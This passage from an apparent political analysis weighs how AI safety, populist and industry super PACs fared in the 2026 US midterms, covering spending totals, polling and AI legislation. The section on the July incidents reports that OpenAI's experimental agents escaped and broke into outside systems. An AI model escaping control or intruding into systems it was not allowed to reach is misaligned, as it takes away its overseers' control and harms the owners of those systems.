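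AI safety groups described the race as a success. In a press report that Encode AI reposted, Brad Carson of Public First called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it had shown how much money his side could raise. Nathan Calvin of Encode said politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future. Both men had an interest in playing down an expensive loss, but later events support them. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a spokesman for Ron Conway, a donor, said Conway regretted his donation. The network also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

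The primary came three months before the September attacks, so it can't show whether they worked.

### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Gage sets out how the main AI groups did in the races where they spent money:

| Group | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, supporting Democrats | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Its four named candidates won, including Wiener |
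| Public First, supporting Republicans | Binding rules for leading AI companies | Four named candidates lost and one, Senator Pete Ricketts, won |
| Tomorrow Together | Punish candidates friendly to the AI industry | All six targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Punish candidates friendly to the AI industry | All five general-election targets lost |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law | Lost three competitive races, won safe seats and one Florida House seat |

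Public First's results are the most useful evidence here because the network supported candidates in both parties with the same main donor. All four of its Democrats won, and four of its five Republicans lost. If its links to Anthropic and EA had put voters off, its Democrats should have done badly too. Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. In Florida's 25th district, the industry's candidate, a Democrat, beat the Republican whom Public First supported. The candidate's party clearly mattered more than the source of the money.

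The Democratic wave also makes the populist groups' record of 11 wins out of 11 look better than it was. Nearly all their targets were Republicans, and Democrats took more than 40 House seats that year. One exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

Wiener's win is better evidence about reputation. He ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat would almost certainly have won in any year, so the national wave can't explain why he won rather than another Democrat. His opponents had been calling him an ally of effective altruists since 2024, and many people in the city work for companies his bills would regulate. Voters elected him anyway, with the help of $3 million that Public First gave in October to a super PAC supporting him. He had also represented the city in the state senate for years and was well known for his work on housing. His victory shows that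 a candidate can win despite a link to EA, but we can't tell from it whether the link lost him votes.

One advertisement in Montana suggests that at least one campaign wasn't worried about being associated with effective altruism (EA). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Was this the AI election?* that the advertisement featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In 2024, staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology had reportedly threatened to resign over his EA ties. Two and a half years later, and weeks after the Pentagon had denounced EA, a campaign in a conservative state thought he would win it votes. Most viewers had probably never heard of him and saw only a scientist who was worried about AI.

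### How much each side spent

AI safety and populist super PACs spent $44.4 million on the elections and the industry's super PACs spent $27.9 million, according to the count to 6 November that Gage uses. The groups that wanted more regulation therefore accounted for about 61% of the total. Other published figures are higher because they measure different things:

| Source | Amount | What it measures |
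|---|---|---|
| Gage | $72.3 million | Reported spending by AI-focused super PACs to 6 November |
| Stan, citing the tracker Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats |
| Campaign Legal Center | Over $180 million | Donations to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the election |

The Campaign Legal Center counted money that donors had given, not money that groups had spent on candidates. Groups may not spend everything they receive, and Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million left. The Center's figure also includes donations to nonprofits, which can spend money on things other than elections.

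The $180 million also includes money given to support regulation, because the Center groups Anthropic with OpenAI and their investors as one industry even though they funded opposite sides. The largest gifts Gage names are $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman together, and $40 million from Anthropic. Anthropic's gift, which went to the side that wanted stricter rules, is more than a third of the $115 million total for these gifts.

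Even the narrower counts differ a little. Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that Leading the Future and its affiliates had already spent $28.4 million, slightly more than Gage's later total for the whole industry side. But the gap between the two sides is much larger than that discrepancy, so it is fairly safe to say the industry was outspent.

That result is mostly evidence about Anthropic and its employees, who had become extremely rich, and it tells us little about whether EA's reputation had recovered. It is still remarkable for a cause that had supposedly lost its main donor in 2022.

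### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

Industry groups argued before the election that voters didn't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were preparing to take credit for victories they hadn't caused. On 30 October, Hashim and colleagues largely accepted the first point in Transformer, writing that AI was not a top issue for many voters and that no candidate would be able to credibly attribute a win or loss to it. They thought AI still had a small but meaningful effect by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills.

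*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) repeated on 4 November that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Transformer would have had reason to exaggerate AI's importance, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, also says it is unclear how strongly AI affected the races for Congress, and notes that more voters cited other factors, such as government corruption and the cost of living.

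Figures from Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster at Cygnal, also support the industry's argument. AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, so voters can give the winners permission to act on an issue that did little to decide the election.

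Others gave AI more credit for the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed guardrails, but she is a congresswoman with two AI bills to promote, so one would expect her to argue this.

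### Data centres and electricity bills

Much of the anger at AI had little to do with catastrophic risk. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Chow thinks this anger helped Democrats win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future made its largest bet of the general election in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews won after nicknaming her opponent "Data Center Darline".

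Campaign advertising followed the same pattern. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies and wanted Democrats to draw this lesson, but it still reported that the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. Only some candidates warned about dangers from AI itself.

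Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres while he was calling fears of AI a hoax. Hostility to the AI industry was therefore respectable in both parties, and attacking effective altruists was unlikely to sway voters angry about their electricity bills.

### The incidents of July

The escape of OpenAI's experimental agents in July better explains the new interest in catastrophic risk. Data centres can explain why voters wanted to punish the industry, but not why Guthrie wanted a switch to turn off rogue models or why the White House wanted reports of incidents. Both proposals were direct responses to what the agents had done.

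Hashim and Irwin also blame the "rogue AI incidents" for Leading the Future's troubles. The network had committed to overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. That position became very hard to defend once people had seen AI models break into outside systems. The incidents still mattered after the election, when Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected Congress to investigate how the companies had responded (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*).

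The events of 2026 fit Anton Leicht's argument that AI safety was politically weak because there had been no visible disaster. The July incidents were much smaller than the catastrophe that safety advocates had warned about, but support for their proposals grew quickly in both parties, even while the administration was trying hard to discredit them.

The incidents also make the effect of the attacks harder to measure, just as the release of ChatGPT could have masked any damage from FTX's collapse. Perhaps ten more Republicans would have supported a kill switch if Trump hadn't called the danger a hoax. By September, liberals were much more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and Trump's remarks could have helped keep that gap open. Comparing Republican legislators' positions in August and October could help settle this, but nobody seems to have recorded them systematically.

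### Republican votes in 2027

The attacks could still matter, because AI safety now depends heavily on one party. Public First's plan to elect sympathetic Republicans mostly failed, and Forlini reports fears that attacking EA could destroy the common ground that was forming between the parties. Some Democrats want the independent audits that AI safety groups have asked for, while others want to start with children's safety or a ban on new data centres. A party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." Trump's attacks won't necessarily make EA popular on the left, where critics like Gyauch-Lewis continued to associate it with Silicon Valley's rich.

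Hashim nevertheless thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. He expects a bill early in 2027 that would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might finish with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. He thought those votes should be easier to find now that Republicans had lost so badly under Trump.

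Trump would also have to sign the bill. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives. On Hashim's numbers, an override would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted for it. Those Republicans would have to defy a president who had called the danger a hoax. In many of their districts, the primary voters who could punish them will have heard of effective altruism mainly from Trump.
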